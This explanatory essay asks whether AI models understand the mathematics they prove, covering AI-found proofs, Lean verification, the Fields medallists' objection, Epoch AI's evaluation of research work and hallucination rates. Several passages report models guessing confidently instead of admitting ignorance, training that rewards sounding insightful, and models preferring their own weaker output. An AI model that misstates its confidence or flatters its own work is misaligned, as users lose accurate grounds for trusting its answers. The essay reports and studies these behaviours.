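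Marcus is right that the proof doesn't show what Claude could do alone. But DOCTOR's users supplied the knowledge they thought they had found in the program, and Alpöge can't have done that for the whole proof, because he says he hasn't yet mastered large parts of it.

### An algorithm that needed less guidance

Suppose an engineer wants to connect three towns by cable, and the possible links cost 3, 4 and 5. The two cheapest links connect all three towns for 7. Computer scientists call the cheapest set of links that connects every town a minimum spanning tree. They had fast methods for finding one in a large network, but they didn't know whether a method without random choices could always run in linear time, where doubling the size of the network roughly doubles the work.

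The best such method came "ridiculously *close*", Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Its running time was proportional to n × α(n), where n is the size of the network and α(n) grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network anyone could build. Removing the α(n) factor was an open problem for decades. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent roughly two years on it.

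In *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (23 November 2026), Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. Their account is more credible because researchers normally gain by claiming ideas as their own.

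The new method will save hardly any computing time, since α(n) was already tiny, but that doesn't make it weaker evidence that the model can draw conclusions. Marcus's point about expert guidance has little force here, and it doesn't fit many of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta* report that most of them came from a single prompt.

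The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta* that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A sceptic could say that the models therefore only recombined what they had read. But a mathematician's proof also builds on earlier work, and the teacher's test is whether someone can get from what they already know to a conclusion that follows from it.

### Why style can't help a proof pass

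*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking. In Lean, a small core program called the kernel tests each step against a fixed set of rules. A tired referee may miss a gap in a paper when the author writes "it is easy to see that", but the kernel has no rule that accepts such a phrase.

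A machine-checked proof is therefore a different kind of evidence from a fluent answer. A system can write confident prose even when its reasoning is unsound, but an unsound proof should fail the check. Aaronson noted in November that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, although several without one had needed retraction.

Lean's kernel doesn't check whether a proved theorem is the one people care about. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean also allows zero, which makes the statement false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept the false statement as properly written, although nobody could prove it. Buzzard also reports that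 in about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who hears only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

People therefore still have to read the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the statement in Lean's shared library of mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proved exactly the library's statement. Several separately written checkers had also accepted the proof, which matters because a bug in one checker could let a false proof through. One checker took less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland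 (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Some of these proofs are valid but so hard to read that a judge who went by fluency alone might prefer DOCTOR's replies. In October OpenAI released a proof, with a Lean certificate, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, as saying the paper was "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without AI help.

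### Could blind search have found the proofs?

A Lean certificate shows that a proof is valid but not how it was found. In principle, a program that understood nothing could prove any provable theorem by listing every possible proof in order of length and checking each one. But if each step of a 100-step proof offered only ten options, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ candidates, so blind search can't explain these results, just as Block's table can't explain a real conversation.

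Trial and error with a checker is a more realistic alternative. A model can propose a lemma, a small intermediate result, and try again if the check fails. The checker confirms that the lemma is true, but not that it is useful. Almost none of the endless true lemmas about whole numbers help with the Riemann hypothesis. Maier reports that volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the released code. Even if many were unnecessary, they had to include enough to prove the conclusion.

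This is strong evidence that the models can draw valid conclusions in mathematics. It doesn't rebut Searle's argument or settle whether a model's words refer to things. Mathematics suits a system trained on text particularly well, because the meaning of a term like "prime number" lies almost entirely in its relations to other concepts.

### The medallists' objection

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration about AI companies' pursuit of famous problems. It appears in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) and predates both of the November results. The signatories accept that language models can solve major open problems in many fields, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding and insight.

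Their reasoning resembles the doubt that fluency shows understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be "a certain sign of new insights", because a person had to develop those insights to find it. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the work until students could learn it. If a machine produces solutions faster than anyone can absorb them, a solved problem no longer shows that mathematicians understand the subject better.

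The medallists' declaration is concerned with human understanding. It isn't an argument that models lack understanding, although people could easily quote it that way. A model might understand a proof that no mathematician has yet worked through, or produce a valid proof without being able to explain why it works.

The comparison with fluency also has a limit. DOCTOR's "Please go on" is fluent but contains no information about the user's problem, whereas a valid proof contains enough reasons to establish its theorem. Those reasons may be scattered among thousands of trivial steps, but mathematicians can extract them later.

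Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding. In his reply in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that standards of mathematical understanding have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He expects it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces. That forecast is reasonable, but mathematicians haven't yet interpreted most of these results.

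The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further than the medallists in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They hold that people must be able to share and follow a proof and gain insight from it, which the AI proofs haven't allowed. By that definition, Alpöge and Claude haven't yet produced a proof. But whether the conclusion follows from the axioms doesn't depend on the definition, and Weizenbaum asked only about valid conclusions.

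Understanding why something is true demands more, and there is less evidence that models can do it. A good student who has proved a theorem can usually pick out the two or three steps that matter. Alpöge and Claude's draft of a prose version of their proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge noticed that its first theorem began by explaining that a number other than ½ must be either more or less than ½, which no number theorist needs to be told. Three days after the release, Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end.

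That may change quickly. A 76,000-line version appeared on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It is less than a two-hundredth of the original length, so most of the first version was unnecessary, but it is still far too long for anyone to take in at one sitting.

### Work that no program can check

Weizenbaum also expected a program to select what was worth keeping. A research report tests this more directly than a proof does, because the writer has to decide which results matter, while a proof can include any amount of irrelevant material and still be valid.

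In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI reports giving six recent models tasks from its own work and grading the results by hand. On every task, all six fell short of the standard it expects of its employees. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

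GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Astra produced the main ideas for the spanning-tree algorithm, and someone who knew only about the algorithm would probably have expected Astra to do better at identifying the main finding of a study.

Epoch's results don't show that the models failed to understand the tasks. They come from one organisation, which set a demanding standard and judged the work itself, and many capable people would also fall short of that standard. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. But missing the key finding reveals more about understanding than writing a clumsy paragraph does, because a person has to see what follows from the results to know which one is important.

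In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A likely explanation is the way models are trained. A program can check a proof, but no program can reliably tell whether a report has emphasised the right result, so training can reward a report for sounding insightful.

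A checker also helps while the model is working. If it rejects nine of a model's ten ideas for a proof, the user may see only the tenth. A model that writes a report has no such filter, and Epoch's models tended to stop at their first attempt. This could explain why models produce new ideas in mathematics but recycle old ones elsewhere. Researchers could test this by collecting 50 attempts at one of Epoch's tasks and having an expert pick the best. If the best attempt was original and well judged, the model could produce good ideas but couldn't recognise them. If all 50 were unoriginal, the model lacked the ideas as well.

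### Guessing and declining

A person who understands a subject usually has some sense of what they don't know about it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures something similar with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that a model can answer or decline. Its "hallucination rate" leaves out the questions the model gets right and looks at what it does with the rest:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined)

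If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its rate is 10 wrong answers out of the 40 questions it did not answer correctly, or 25%. A model that never declines has a rate of 100%, even if it answers most questions correctly.

The rates for leading models in autumn 2026 ranged from 4% to 59%. The first three in the table come from Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and the last from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The other columns show how much evidence an answer from each model would give that the model knew the fact, for someone who started from even odds.

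| Model | Hallucination rate | Likelihood ratio of receiving an answer | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 25 | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 9 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 2 | 67% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 1.7 | 63% |

The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the hallucination rate. By definition, a model answers every question it gets right, so the ratio depends only on how often it answers the others. An answer from Argon is good evidence that Argon knows the fact, because it nearly always declines when it doesn't, while an answer from Astra is much weaker evidence.

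Readers can't see this difference in the prose, because Astra can write a sentence with an invented date as smoothly as one with the correct date. To learn that one model guesses 15 times as readily as another, someone has to ask both models many questions with known answers and count how often each one guesses.

A low rate isn't the same as knowing more, and a program that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. Suppose a bold model can answer 80 questions in 100 and has Astra's rate, while a cautious one can answer 40 and has Argon's. The bold model gives 80 right answers and about 12 wrong ones, and the cautious model gives 40 right and about 2 wrong. A novelist looking for background detail might prefer the first, and a pharmacist checking a dose should prefer the second. (The accuracy figures here are invented.)

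A model that often guesses may do so more from habit than from an inability to recognise what it doesn't know. Students guess in exams that don't penalise wrong answers, even when they know they are guessing. If developers reward a model for correct answers and treat a wrong answer no worse than "I don't know", it will learn to guess too. It may have internal signals of uncertainty that its answers don't convey, like the models that Steyvers and colleagues tested. Weizenbaum's complaint still applies, because the user sees only the guess.

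### Facts a model lacks and questions it misreads

AA-Omniscience covers only part of what Weizenbaum wanted. He was concerned with programs misunderstanding their users, and his 1967 ELIZA dealt with this by asking whether a ball was a circle. A model might decline obscure history questions perfectly and still misread an ordinary request without noticing, or carry on from an impossible premise, as most of the models in Golsefid's tests did.

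Anthropic describes a more encouraging case from an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude couldn't prove the hypothesis but found a new related result. It offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist validate it, and two of the company's mathematicians then examined the work.

That was good advice, and DOCTOR could never have had a reason for giving it. But the advice would suit almost any new result, right or wrong, much as DOCTOR's "I am not sure I understand you fully" suits almost any remark. The evidence would have been better if Claude had named the step it trusted least and the mathematicians had then found that this step needed work.
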